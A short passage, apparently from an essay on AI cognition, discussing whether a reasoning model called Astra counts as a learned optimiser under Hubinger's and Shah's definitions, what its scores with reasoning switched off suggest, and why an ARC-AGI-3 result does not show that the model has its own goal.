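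Whether that makes the model a learned optimiser depends on whether its written notes count as part of it. If they do, the model can meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition, since the notes may list several plans and the result those plans are meant to achieve. The network alone may not meet it if each pass only adds the next few words. Written reasoning clearly satisfies Shah's looser definition.

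The text may not contain all of the search, however. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. It could write notes in its replies, but it evidently didn't need long deliberation before each move. Some of the search for good moves may therefore happen within single passes through the network, as it does in Leela, or training may have stored enough useful rules to make that search unnecessary.

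ARC tests supply the system's objective. In ARC-AGI-3, the system has to work out what counts as winning, but its prompt includes the instruction to win, so a high score doesn't show that it has a goal of its own.
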